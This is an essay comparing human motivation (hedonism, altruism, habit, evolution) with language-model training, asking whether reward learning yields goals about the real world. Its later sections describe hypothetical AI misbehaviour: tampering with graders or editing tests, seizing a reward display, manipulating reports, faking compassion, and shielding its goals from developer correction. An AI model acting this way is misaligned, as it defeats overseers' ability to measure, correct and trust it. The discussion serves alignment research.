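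Deathbed promises also separate wanting comfort from wanting a good outcome. Suppose a dying woman must leave her dog with one of her two brothers. One would convince her that he will look after the dog, then abandon it. The other would look after it well but always sounds unreliable. If she wants only to die reassured, she should prefer that others choose the first brother and let him convince her. If she wants the dog to be cared for, she should prefer that they choose the second, even though she will worry until she dies.

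The brother who keeps his promise after his sister dies can't be thanked by her either. But he may keep it because he thinks people should keep promises, not because he cares about his sister's wishes or the dog. The encyclopedia points out that people may have ultimate desires to follow the norms of their culture, and that studies of helping have hardly begun to rule this out. A desire to have kept a promise is still about more than experience, since a false memory of keeping it would not satisfy the desire.

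People who give to distant strangers are alive when their gifts help someone, but they often can't observe the benefit even in principle. Someone who pays for mosquito nets may prevent a child's death from malaria, but nobody can tell which child would have died without a net.

Warm glow might explain many of these gifts, because one donation hardly changes a large charity's total. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that once others had given more than about $62 for a child's books, a student with $40 would have given more only for the warm glow. But that result depends on how much need remains. A child with $62 worth of books has plenty to read, while a bed net charity with a million donors may still have millions of children to reach. A donor who cares about outcomes could therefore have as good a reason to buy the millionth net as the first.

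Batson and Shaw suggest that concern for others starts from attachments like a parent's to a child, which probably have a genetic basis but can extend much further, as adoption shows. They expect attachments formed by noticing similarities to be weaker than those formed through personal contact. If they are right, we should expect people's concern for strangers abroad to be weak, and its weakness doesn't show that the concern is about something else.

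### A habit or a goal?

Habit is a simpler explanation for why people help when they will never learn the result. Children who share a toy usually see a smile and hear thanks, and adults who help a neighbor usually do too. After thousands of such rewards, people may go on helping when no reward can come, just as someone may reach for a light switch during a power cut. The encyclopedia describes a proposal by Gęsiarz and Crockett that some helping works this way. In their account, a habitual system repeats whatever brought reward in the past, without considering what the action will achieve now. Another system produces inborn responses that helped the person's ancestors reproduce.

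Psychologists have a standard way to distinguish habits from goals in animals. In the early 1980s, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by making them feel sick after eating them. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered pellets, so they could not learn from pressing it that it led to something they now disliked. They still pressed it less, apparently because they had been pressing to get the pellets. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing anyway, which suggests that pressing had become a habit.

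The charity experiments similarly change what a gift will achieve and test whether people respond at once. Crumpler and Grossman removed the entire benefit, and many participants kept giving. Habit could explain this as well as warm glow does. In the fire experiment, students changed their gifts as the foundation's contribution changed. They made all six decisions before learning which one would count, so they could not have discovered by trial and error that smaller gifts felt just as good. A habit of giving half would have produced Omar's choices, but most students chose differently.

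Batson and Shaw offer two further signs of a goal. A person with a goal looks for another route if one is blocked, and stops trying if the goal comes about by other means. A woman who sends her cousin money because she wants him to be able to pay his rent will find another way to get it to him if the bank rejects her transfer, and will stop sending it if he gets rich. If she were sending it out of habit, she would keep sending it after he got rich.

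A habit of giving that depends on thanks should weaken when the thanks stop. Researchers could test this by following people who give anonymously for many years and never hear about the results. If these people keep giving, and still give wherever they learn that the need is greatest, habit becomes a poor explanation. It would be harder to rule out that a private satisfaction rewards every gift.

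Studies of very young children give a little evidence against the habit explanation. Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy. Some evidence suggests that rewarding children for this kind of help makes them less willing to help later. If helping were only a habit built by rewards, another reward should have strengthened it. But by 18 months, these children had probably already been rewarded with many smiles for handing things to people.

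A desire learned through reward can be a desire for something other than reward. In the dog example, reward gave value to the feature for "dog present", and the agent then valued a dog behind a closed door. The encyclopedia describes a similar view from Piccinini and Schulz, who hold that an ultimate desire for another person's welfare counts as a form of altruism even if learning from reward produced it. A woman who learned to care about other people through years of smiles and thanks may now send money to a village she will never visit because she wants the people there to have clean water. Her history of reward helps the argument about AI, because concern that formed without any help from reward would not be evidence about the goals that reward can produce.

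## Could all these choices still be aimed at good feelings?

The woman who sends money to the village may enjoy picturing clean water there, and she might feel guilty if she kept the money. Someone may refuse the experience machine because the thought of abandoning their family hurts. If people act only to get good feelings and avoid bad ones, then nobody has an ultimate desire about anything beyond their own experience, and step 2 of the argument about AI is false.

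Abraham Lincoln supposedly explained his own conduct this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* retells a story in which he broke off a conversation to rescue some drowning piglets, then insisted he had done it for his own peace of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a similar remark by Thomas Hobbes, who gave money to a beggar and explained that doing so also relieved his own distress.

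Psychological hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain motivate people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* distinguishes it from the ethical claim that only pleasure has value. It is also narrower than psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately want only their own benefit. Egoism allows for ultimate desires for wealth, power or survival, which are selfish but about the world.

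So the threat to step 2 is hedonism. A goal about the world doesn't even have to be sensible. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. The madman could arrange in his will for this to happen after his death, when he would not be there to enjoy it.

### Three roles for pleasure

*In Defense of Happiness* (Silverstein, 2000) explains how a desire for reality could come from pleasure. It draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who think that people come to want things for their own sake when those things have repeatedly made them happy. Someone may take up philosophy because it is fun and later want to study it even when it isn't. People also repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want contact with reality. The experience machine is a rare case in which losing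 that contact would be pleasant, but people already have the desire by the time they consider the machine.

Silverstein agrees with Nozick that people who refuse the experience machine care about more than their experiences. He defends the view that only happiness makes a life good for the person living it, but he argues that people can want things that don't make their lives better. In his account of how desires form, a history of good feelings produces desires for other things, which supports the argument about AI.

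Three different claims about pleasure are easy to confuse here. The table applies them to a mother who wants her son to be safe.

| Claim | What it means for the mother |
|---|---|
| Past pleasure caused the desire | She came to care about him partly because being with him felt good |
| The thought of the outcome is pleasant now | She feels good when she imagines him safe |
| The aim is future pleasure | She wants him to be safe only because she expects to feel good |

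Her goal is experience-directed only if she is aiming at pleasure. Past pleasure may explain why she has the desire without being what she desires. William James made a similar point about a steamship, which burns coal to cross the ocean even though burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

She is drawn to a plan that protects her son because of what she thinks it will do for him. Her pleasant feeling at the thought of his safety may be part of how her brain evaluates the plan, much as the agent in the dog example judged plans by its present values. If the pleasant thought were her aim, she could sit at home and imagine him safe.

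Garson (2016) makes a related distinction in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. "Inferential hedonism" is the view that people want other things only because they believe those things will bring pleasure. "Reinforcement hedonism" is the view that people can want anything for its own sake, including other people's welfare, but that such a desire lasts only while it is associated with pleasure. Garson rejects inferential hedonism and accepts reinforcement hedonism.

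The association can come from imagination. A father who hasn't seen his children for a long time may enjoy imagining a reunion, and Garson thinks this pleasure helps keep his desire to see them alive. This may also be why a parent's concern for a child who has moved abroad doesn't fade the way the value of the dog did. But the explanation may be too easy, because people enjoy imagining almost anything they want. Testing it would require a measure of pleasure that doesn't depend on what people want.

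Reinforcement hedonism implies that a goal about the world may be fragile. Silverstein says that if studying philosophy stopped making him happy, he would keep doing it for a while but not indefinitely. While his goal lasted, it would still be about philosophy.

### Butler's stone

In a sermon published in 1726, the bishop Joseph Butler argued that pleasure can't be all that people want. He thought people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they already have an appetite for food. Similarly, second place will please a runner who hoped to finish in the top three and disappoint one who cared only about winning, so the pleasure seems to depend on what each runner wanted beforehand.

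This is a good answer to the claim that an act must have been done for the pleasure that followed it. If Lincoln had not cared about the pigs, leaving them would not have disturbed his peace of mind.

But Butler's argument doesn't show which desires are ultimate. As Sober and Wilson point out, a person might want food only because they expect to enjoy it. Likewise, the runner might have wanted to finish in the top three only because she thought it would feel good. Butler could add the premise that pleasure depends on an ultimate desire for something other than pleasure, but hedonists deny that premise. Some pleasures also seem to need no earlier desire, as when Marge unexpectedly loved frog legs.

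### A pill for a worried father

To find out what someone ultimately wants, we can separate the outcome from the feeling. Suppose a man's daughter is seriously ill in another country, and he can afford either her treatment or a pill that changes what he believes. If he buys the pill, she will die, but he will forget taking it and be certain for the rest of his life that she recovered. If he buys the treatment, she will recover, but he will never hear from her and will always believe that she died.

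| What the father goes by | What he should choose |
|---|---|
| Whether his daughter lives | The treatment |
| How he will feel from now on | The pill |
| Which option is less painful to think about now | Probably the treatment |

If he chooses the treatment, his desire is satisfied, but he never feels satisfied. May (2011) also draws this distinction in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*.

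Many parents would presumably choose the treatment. A hedonist might explain the father's choice by how terrible he would feel as he reached for the pill, but that brief guilt would have to outweigh decades of grief. Suppose each day of peace of mind adds 1 point, each day of grief subtracts 1, and he has 10,000 days left to live. The pill gives him 10,000 points, minus the guilt he feels before it works, while the treatment gives him −10,000. The treatment is better for him only if a minute of guilt subtracts more than 20,000 points, as much as 55 years of grief. Silverstein agrees with Nozick's similar point about the experience machine, that a few moments of distress would not make a rational person who cared only about experience give up a lifetime of happiness.

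Perhaps the father doesn't add up his future feelings and just picks whichever option is less painful to consider. This would explain his refusal, but it would also mean that he isn't aiming at future pleasure. The thought of his daughter dying hurts him, so he chooses as a man with a goal about his daughter would.

A hedonist has a better reply, which is that the father may be pursuing good feelings but wrongly predicting how he will feel. In ordinary life, a father who abandons his daughter can expect to feel guilty for years. He may have learned this so thoroughly that at some level he still expects guilt, even though he knows the pill would prevent it.

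Taking the pill wouldn't prove hedonism either. The father might care about his daughter for her own sake and still be unable to face a lifetime of grief.

### What kind of parent would evolution favor?

Sober and Wilson think evolutionary theory can provide evidence where experiments on helping can't. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, they asked how natural selection would have motivated human parents to look after their children. It could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. It could instead have given them ultimate desires only for pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and made them feel bad when their children were in trouble. Or it could have given them both kinds of desire.

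Sober and Wilson asked whether the genes for each design would have been available, how much energy the design would use, and how reliably it would get parents to help. They saw no advantage for hedonism in availability or energy, and they thought a direct desire would be more reliable.

A hedonistic parent will help her child only if several steps work. In one version, she learns that her child needs help, feels bad about it, believes that helping will end the bad feeling, and therefore wants to help. Sober and Wilson argued that the child's trouble might not always distress her. Evolution would also have to make these feelings strong enough that she cared more about her child's well-being than about chocolate ice cream.

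Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, replies that fear has the same weaknesses. People could have evolved a direct desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger. They evolved fear instead, even though it has to be much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe. If fear could evolve despite that problem, so could a similar mechanism for parental care.

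Sober and Wilson also argued that two routes to helping are more reliable than one. If a direct desire to help and a desire to avoid distress each worked 90% of the time and failed independently, at least one would work 99% of the time. Stich answers that backups have drawbacks and that natural selection often doesn't produce them, which is why people have only one heart, for example.

He takes another of their arguments more seriously. Suppose a mother cares for her baby only in order to feel good, and finds that getting up every night to comfort the baby makes her feel no better. If she learns from experience, she should conclude that this is a poor way to feel good, and do less of it. A mother who wants the baby to be well for its own sake doesn't have that reason to do less.

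Stich answers that the hedonistic mother's expectation might not be an ordinary belief. People follow the grammar of their language using mental rules that they can't observe in themselves, and a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change how they speak. Stich calls such states sub-doxastic. They work somewhat like beliefs, but ordinary evidence and reasoning hardly affect them. If a mother has a sub-doxastic state representing that she will feel bad unless she helps her child, disappointing nights won't remove it. She will want to help as reliably as a mother who has a direct desire to help, although her ultimate desire is to feel good.

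The hedonist can use the same idea to explain why the father refuses the pill. A sub-doxastic expectation of guilt could persist despite everything the father has learned about what the pill does.

Garson replies that Stich may have narrowed the difference in reliability without removing it. The hedonistic design still has an extra part, and a mutation could prevent that part from developing. Even a small difference in how many children survive can have large effects over many generations. Garson also cites Armin Schulz's 2011 response to Stich in arguing that the evolutionary argument can contribute to a convincing case for altruism when combined with evidence from neuroscience and social psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulz later argued that natural selection can favor altruism because it is efficient. It might save effort because a parent with a direct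 desire doesn't have to work out how each act of care will affect her own feelings.

The assumption that both designs were equally available is more doubtful. If Turner is right about what genes can specify, genes can't directly attach a desire to the concept of a child's welfare. They could more easily make a baby's cry unpleasant and its smile rewarding. A parent might begin by responding to these signals and, through learning, end up with an ultimate desire for the child to be well.

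If evolution installed concern for children directly, Sober and Wilson's argument would support step 2 of the AI argument but weaken step 3, the claim that such goals form through learning.

### What behavior can't settle

Behavior can refute a hedonist who makes specific claims about what people expect and how they weigh it. If a father understood the pill, believed it would work and cared only about his feelings over the rest of his life, he would take it. His refusal would show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. A hedonist can always give up the assumption about what the father expects, and Stich's sub-doxastic states make this reply hard to rule out.

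The evolutionary argument doesn't avoid the difficulty. Rosas (2002), in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, argues that it relies on the same everyday patterns of inference about beliefs and desires as the psychology experiments, so Sober and Wilson were confused to defend it while rejecting the experiments. Stich (2013), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, thinks it may be too early to look for an evolutionary explanation, since it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists.

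Behavior still favors the view that some goals are about the world, though it can't prove it. Hedonism is attractive mainly because it explains everything people do with one kind of motive. That advantage shrinks if it needs a hidden and mistaken forecast to explain why a father refuses the pill, and another to explain why someone with no belief in an afterlife cares what happens after death. A goal about the world explains both choices without such forecasts.

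Evidence about the brain could help decide between them. In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo defended hedonism on the grounds that the brain's reward center, which drives motivation, is also its pleasure center. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder objects that the reward center can activate the pleasure center but is distinct from it, based on Berridge's experiments separating "wanting" from liking. If Schroeder is right, the reward a brain learns from need not be pleasure. Reinforcement hedonism might then be false, but the argument about AI would still hold, because it requires only learning from reward.

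Garson thinks the separation of wanting from liking does not yet refute inferential hedonism. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively seek more of their medication without greatly enjoying it. But he reports, citing Berridge, that there is no well-documented case of a person strongly wanting something while believing it will bring no pleasure at all.

Another of Anthony Dickinson's experiments shows how feelings could change a goal without being part of it. He let rats drink sugar water and made them nauseous hours later. The next time, they still went for the sugar water, but it made them feel sick as soon as they tasted it, and they quickly stopped wanting it. Dickinson thinks pleasure and pain serve to adjust the value an animal places on things like food and water, which keeps its goals in line with its body's needs. Garson thinks this fits naturally with reinforcement hedonism,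 but he concedes that inferential hedonism can explain the rats' behavior too. They may have wanted sugar water only for the pleasure they expected, and stopped wanting it when they learned that it now made them feel sick.

A more decisive experiment would temporarily stop a mother from expecting any pleasure or relief from her son's safety, while leaving her understanding of his situation intact. She should lose interest at once if she wanted him safe only as a means to feeling good. If she had come to want his safety for its own sake, she should still try to protect him, at least until further experience weakened the desire. Researchers would have to find the expectation in her brain and switch it off, because a sub-doxastic expectation could persist even if she were told that she would feel nothing and believed it.

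## Where does the comparison with AI training hold, and where does it fail?

Suppose the mother wants her son to be safe for his own sake, and came to want this partly through reward. To conclude anything about AI, we still need step 5 of the argument, which holds that AI training resembles human learning in the respects that produced such goals. Nobody knows exactly which respects those are, so the best we can do is compare the two processes part by part and ask what each difference might change.

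### How developers train a language model to act

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It becomes an agent when other software acts on its output, for example by running its commands and returning the results to it. Developers usually train such an agent in three stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each error leads to small changes in the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA chose the first 15 trillion mainly for variety and the rest mainly for quality. Much of the text came from the web, and other AI models wrote some of it.

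The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of the behavior its developers want. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, other AI models produced many of these examples, such as attempts to fix bugs in real software. NVIDIA filtered out attempts in which the agent edited the code but never ran the tests.

The third stage is reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from a second network that learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which ones they prefer, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, or another model that grades the response against a list of criteria. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), networks trained on preferences work for almost any task but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but work only when a program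 can check the outcome.

Developers combine these methods in different ways. Anthropic pays crowd workers to choose between responses, and it trained its 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 toward values it had written in a "constitution". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that developers of reasoning models and agents often use programs that check the answer instead of human preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on automatic checks or rubrics a standard stage.

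*Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes one such reward. The agent answers each question eight times, and another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges every answer against a rubric. The main criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3, and certain mistakes lower the score. If a rubric has one criterion of each weight, for a total of 1.9, an answer that meets only the 1.0 and 0.6 criteria earns 1.6 / 1.9, or about 0.84. If the eight answers average 0.70, this one is 0.14 above average, so training makes the agent more likely to answer that way and less likely to give answers that scored below average.

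This resembles learning from reward prediction error, with the average score of the eight answers in place of the expected reward. If all eight answers fail equally, none is above average and the agent learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* similarly notes that reinforcement learning can't strengthen an attempt the model never makes. The remedy was to train the model briefly on a few hundred good examples, after which some attempts succeeded.

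### Prediction before reward

A child learns to predict the world and learns from reward at the same time, while a language model does most of its learning to predict before it learns from reward. This helps designers because a model trained on text about diamonds, children and promises already has concepts that reward can strengthen. But as Turner noted, it also already has the concept of reward, like the agent in the dog example, which came to value reward as much as it valued the dog.

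Brains and language models may be most alike in prediction. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) tracked how closely models' internal activity matched activity in human brains. In language models, the match began improving within the first 1% of training and was stable by about 10%. This suggests that predicting text produces some of the representations that people have. It isn't evidence about goals, because these models were still only learning to predict.

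Pretraining text also describes human goals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If this is right, a model might acquire a goal about the world by imitation. Human writing often describes parents who want their children to be safe, and later training might select a character who shares that concern.

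Training on human text makes AI more likely to develop goals about the real world. But Turner and Pope cite people as learners who got such goals from crude rewards. A model that imitates people would instead get them from the text, and reward would only help to select them. The text also describes swindlers and addicts, so imitation alone doesn't ensure that training selects a caring character.

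Reinforcement learning can also be a small adjustment to an existing model. In the experiments on long documents and on Nemotron 3.5 Super, researchers trained only an add-on called an adapter and left the original weights unchanged. One adapter still raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on a software engineering test from 86.9% to 92.1%. Reward can therefore improve a model's performance considerably without rebuilding its concepts, whereas Turner and Byrnes believe that a lifetime of reward builds most of a person's desires.

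What a model learns in pretraining may also last longer than what it learns in fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior from earlier fine-tuning, while behavior from pretraining is far more robust. If so, values that a designer puts into the pretraining text will probably last longer than values added afterward.

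### The grader and the signal

A brain's reward circuits are inside the head and respond to the body and the senses and, if Byrnes is right, partly to thoughts. A language model's grader is usually outside the model and judges what the model writes or does. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behavior or the state of the world, and he expects an AI with such a reward to learn to break rules whenever nobody will notice. It might begin with small, ambiguous violations, get rewarded for the results, and move on to larger ones. A person, by contrast, may feel bad as soon as they think about harming a friend, even if nobody would ever find out. This difference is a reason to doubt that AI training will produce something like compassion.

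However, a grader outside the agent can have evidence that the agent lacks, so AI designers can check rewards against the facts in a way that a child's brain cannot. The designers of the diamond room could open the door and test the stone, and an agent that had put a picture in front of its own camera would then get no reward. The designers would still be relying on observations, but the agent would have to fool their instruments as well as its own.

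*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that when another model does the grading, the reward depends strongly on how good that model is. The paper concludes overall that training tolerates mistaken rewards. That is reassuring about random mistakes, which tend to average out. But if a particular trick always fools the grader, the agent can learn the trick.

Brains and language models also differ in credit assignment. The monkeys' dopamine neurons fired at particular moments, such as when the light came on. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that existing methods combine the scores for a rubric's criteria into one number for the entire response. In the experiment on long documents, a response could contain up to 65,536 tokens, so one number might cover a careful search, a false statement and a lucky guess. Over many responses, training can partly separate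 the steps that help from those that only happen alongside them. But if the grader gives higher scores when a model corrects and rechecks its work, the model learns to do this more often without giving better answers.

A deeper difference is what reward strengthens. In the dog example, reward gave value to a feature of the world model, and the agent then used that value to judge plans. Reinforcement learning on a language model mainly changes how likely the model is to write each token. This may produce something like a value for diamonds inside the network, but the method doesn't require it. Byrnes's arguments apply less directly to current models because they concern "brain-like AGI", a kind of system nobody has invented yet, which would learn desires roughly the way he thinks people do.

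A person's desires also keep changing throughout life, but a model's weights can stay fixed after training. For example, NVIDIA published the finished weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and people can use the model without changing them. A model with fixed weights can't gradually become addicted to something its users give it or come to care more about those users, and any flaw in its goals will remain until someone trains it again.

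### Bodies, childhood and other people

Water becomes less rewarding to a mouse as it drinks, and a person who has just had dinner can think about something else. A program that gives 1 for every correct answer never reduces the reward in this way. People may therefore have more varied goals than an agent trained on a single score. But an agent that never feels hunger or pain lacks some of the strongest reasons people have for neglecting each other.

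*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) criticizes developers for teaching models values only after the models have become capable, and proposes teaching both together from the start. Developers don't always separate the two, since NVIDIA put questions about moral situations into pretraining. Still, children learn not to steal when they are small and easy to catch, which may be why, as Scott Alexander suggested, they settle on never stealing. A language model has been trained on thousands of detective stories before it gets its first reward. If it can already predict what a grader will notice, it may never need a rule as simple as never stealing.

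People also live among others of roughly equal power. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions make it tolerably safe to delegate tasks to people but don't constrain AI systems. Critics of Turner and Pope suspect that rough equality also helps form human values. For example, a healthy person has a reason to support rules that protect the sick, because anyone can fall ill. Someone who had always been able to destroy all opposition might never learn to care about others.

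Turner and Pope's supporters answer that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and that some people care deeply about animals. These cases show that concern doesn't require equal power. But parents and animal lovers all grew up depending on other people, so we can't tell from them how a mind would develop if it had never needed anyone.

### An agent within reach of its grader

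Byrnes writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that "Brain surgery is a lot harder than modifying AI code." Nearly everyone who has directly stimulated their own reward system needed a surgeon to implant the electrode. Drugs give cruder access, and many people avoid the most addictive ones. A software agent, by contrast, may run on the same network as its grader or have permission to edit the tests that determine its reward.

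Easy access makes tampering more likely to happen during training, when reward can reinforce it. The later rounds of the experiment on long documents used 865 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 6,920 attempts in one pass. If an agent had a one in 10,000 chance of stumbling on a way to tamper in each attempt, the chance of it happening at least once in a pass would be 1 − 0.9999^6920, or about 50%. The one in 10,000 figure is made up, and nothing suggests that the agent in that experiment could reach its grader. An attempt that earned a perfect score by tampering would probably score higher than the other seven at the same task, and training would make similar attempts more likely.

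Humans therefore provide only weak evidence that an agent with goals about the world will not tamper with its reward. The evidence would be much stronger if everyone were born with a button that stimulated their reward system and most adults rarely pressed it.

Designers partly control this difference because they, unlike parents, can decide how exposed the reward is. They can run the grader on a separate computer that the agent can't reach, check the grader's results by hand, and stop computing rewards once training ends. An agent could still try to fool the grader through its answers.

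An agent that can access its own code might also protect its goals. Byrnes protects his by not smoking, but he points out that an AI might have more direct options, such as changing its own learning rate, building a successor that learns differently, or making a button that lets it inspect and undo changes to its desires. These methods would protect bad goals too, so an agent that wanted high grades could prevent its developers from correcting it.

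Byrnes says the tendency to resist changes to one's goals is a very strong default but not inevitable, and he cites people as proof. Some teenagers ask their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, yet many older people are glad their views have changed. Cynics might say these older people had no choice and are making the best of it. Even so, humans show that an intelligent agent can have goals about the future and still accept some changes to them.

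### Goals tested only at human ability

One critic of Turner and Pope imagined an AI that runs a company and gets its reward from a display of the share price. While the AI is weak, it raises the price by running the company well. When it becomes strong enough, it takes over the display. Its goal was always about the display, but running the company well used to be the only way to pursue it.

Greater ability can also expose an ambiguity in a goal about the world. A father wants his daughter to be happy and to have a good life, and ordinarily he can make her happy only by helping her have a good life. If he could adjust her brain so that she was happy in any circumstances, he would have to decide what he had wanted all along. No parent has had this power, so we can't infer from parents' behavior what most of them would decide.

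Some critics go further and argue that human values look stable only because people are limited. If people could freely modify themselves and become more intelligent, their values might change greatly. Turner replied by asking whether someone who could choose among value-changing pills, and who understood what each one did, would pick a pill that left almost nothing of their old values. Most people probably wouldn't. But this reply covers only changes that a person can foresee and choose in one step. The father might lose his old values through a thousand small adjustments, each of which seemed to fit what he already wanted.

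Pope compares the human case to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for much larger machines. He argues that until we know exactly why people come to care about each other, we can't conclude that the same process would fail in a far more intelligent mind.

We can't conclude that it would work, either. Engineers can design a plane that weighs a thousand times as much as a bird because they know that lift increases with the area of the wing and the square of the speed. Nobody has a similar formula for how a goal changes with intelligence. Pope's comparison is a good reason to look for one, but until somebody finds it, we can't predict from humans whether the same process would work in a more intelligent AI.

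There is a little indirect evidence from history that some goals can survive a large increase in what people can do. Humanity as a whole has become far more powerful since ancient Egypt, and parents still care about their children. But individual brains and their reward circuits have stayed much the same, so this doesn't test what happens when the mind itself becomes more capable.

### The kindest of a thousand people

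Some people devote their lives to strangers, and others feel no compassion for anyone. Pope sees this variation as a reason for optimism. Finding the most caring of a thousand people would take about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, because halving a thousand candidates ten times leaves roughly one. He thinks training could select far more powerfully. If so little selection gets us from an average person to an exceptionally kind one, there may be plenty of room to improve the process that makes people kind.

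How far selection can raise a trait depends on how well we can measure it. If compassion followed a bell curve, the most compassionate of a thousand people would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If we chose by a test whose scores correlated only 0.5 with real compassion, the top scorer would on average be about 1.6 above it. And if a few of the candidates were pretending, the test might well pick the best pretender. More powerful selection makes this last problem worse, because training that rewards high scores more strongly also rewards any way of faking them more strongly.

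Critics see the same variation as a sign that the process is unreliable. Suppose it produces a callous person one time in a hundred. In a town of 10,000 people, about 100 will be callous, and the other 9,900 can lock their doors and call the police. Now suppose a company trains one AI by an equally reliable process and runs 10,000 copies. There is a 99% chance that no copies are callous and a 1% chance that all are. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but if the AI is callous, there are no kinder copies to restrain the others.

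Both sides have a point, because a process can produce bad results fairly often and still be easy to improve. Variation among people also gives researchers something to study. If they could find out why only some people come to care about animals for the animals' sake, they might learn how to cause that concern on purpose. The variation would help much less if it came from thousands of small genetic and social influences, with no single one that a designer could adjust.

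People also differ more in what they care about than in whether they care about anything beyond their experience. A nurse, a stamp collector and a religious fanatic may all have goals about the world. So the variation is only weak evidence against the claim that such goals are common among people. It is much stronger evidence against the idea that someone could choose which goal develops, since even brothers who grew up in the same house can end up devoted to opposite causes.

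### Byrnes's dilemma

Suppose a hospital trains an AI to help patients recover, and rewards it based on a report that a nurse fills out. Early in training, the AI wants patients to smile, because smiling patients usually get good reports. As training continues, it learns that some patients smile while getting worse, and it comes to want patients to recover. Later, it discovers that it can influence what the nurse writes, and it comes to want good reports. To get an AI that wants patients to recover, the hospital has to stop training after the first change and before the second.

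*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* by Byrnes describes this dilemma. If reward keeps reshaping an agent's desires, the desires will match the reward function more and more closely, including its errors. If the reshaping stops, any flaws they have at that point will remain. The hospital example includes a period when the AI wants the right thing, but Byrnes thinks a system may learn the wrong desire first, such as wanting not to get caught instead of wanting not to lie. In that case, there would be no good time to stop.

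The two failures differ in how well we can predict them. If an agent ends up wanting exactly what its reward function measures, designers can read the function and think about which strategies would score highly. If its desires stop changing before that point, they may depend on the order in which it learned things, or even on the random numbers used to start its training. Byrnes considers this unpredictability the lesser problem with desires that stop changing early.

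Byrnes thinks the greater problem is how the agent will apply its desires to new situations. In 2023 he proposed finding a concept such as "human flourishing" inside an AI, directly making it a very strong desire, and preventing any other desire from becoming as strong. No parent can do this to a child, so AI designers may have an advantage. But he has become more pessimistic about the plan. "Flourishing" is a loose set of associations, and a new technology might produce a situation that fits some of them very well and others badly.

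A person in that situation would keep thinking about it and noticing how they felt, using the same social instincts that gave them the concept of flourishing. An AI with only the concept would have no such feelings to consult. Byrnes thinks this is easy to overlook because when people ask themselves whether something is an example of flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them.

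One reader objected that Anthropic's Claude Opus models can already reason about unusual cases using moral intuitions they got from human text and later training. Byrnes had anticipated something like this in a footnote, arguing that a strange scenario may not be new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. The disagreement is hard to test because a case that testers can easily describe may resemble something the model has read, while Byrnes worries about cases that nobody has yet imagined. He leans toward expecting blatant failures but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

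Human compassion partly avoids the dilemma, if Byrnes is right that the learning behind it stops when nobody else is around. The brain would then be limiting one kind of learning to the situations in which the signal is most reliable, rather than stopping all learning from reward at some age. A designer might do something similar by letting rewards change an AI's attitudes to people only when trustworthy evidence about those people is available. This part of the human mechanism would be worth copying, but someone would have to work out how an AI could recognize those situations and which of its weights hold the attitudes.

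Current developers face both sides of the dilemma. When they publish a model's finished weights, reward stops shaping it, so its flaws remain. When they train it further, they may correct those flaws or erase something good, as Ji's finding about fine-tuning suggests.

### From one kind of learner to another

These differences affect the four possible conclusions about AI very unequally.

| Conclusion | Effect of the differences |
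|---|---|
| World-directed goals are possible | Small, unless such goals require something that only brains have, such as innate detectors for other people |
| They are common | Mixed: human text makes them more likely, but early knowledge of reward and access to graders make reward-seeking more likely too |
| A designer can choose which ones form | Mixed: designers control the data, the reward and the weights, but don't know which features of human learning to copy |
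| They survive great increases in ability | Large: people have never been tested this way, and software may make goals easier both to corrupt and to protect |

The human case can't show how common goals about the real world would be among AI systems, because very different theories predict it equally well. Suppose theory A is that almost any good learner with sensory rewards develops such goals, theory B is that only learners with special reward circuits like those in the human brain do, and theory C is that none do. Before considering humans, someone gives these theories probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The human case rules out C but fits A and B equally well, because humans are good learners and also have the special circuits. The probabilities of A and B therefore rise in proportion, to about 43% and 57%.

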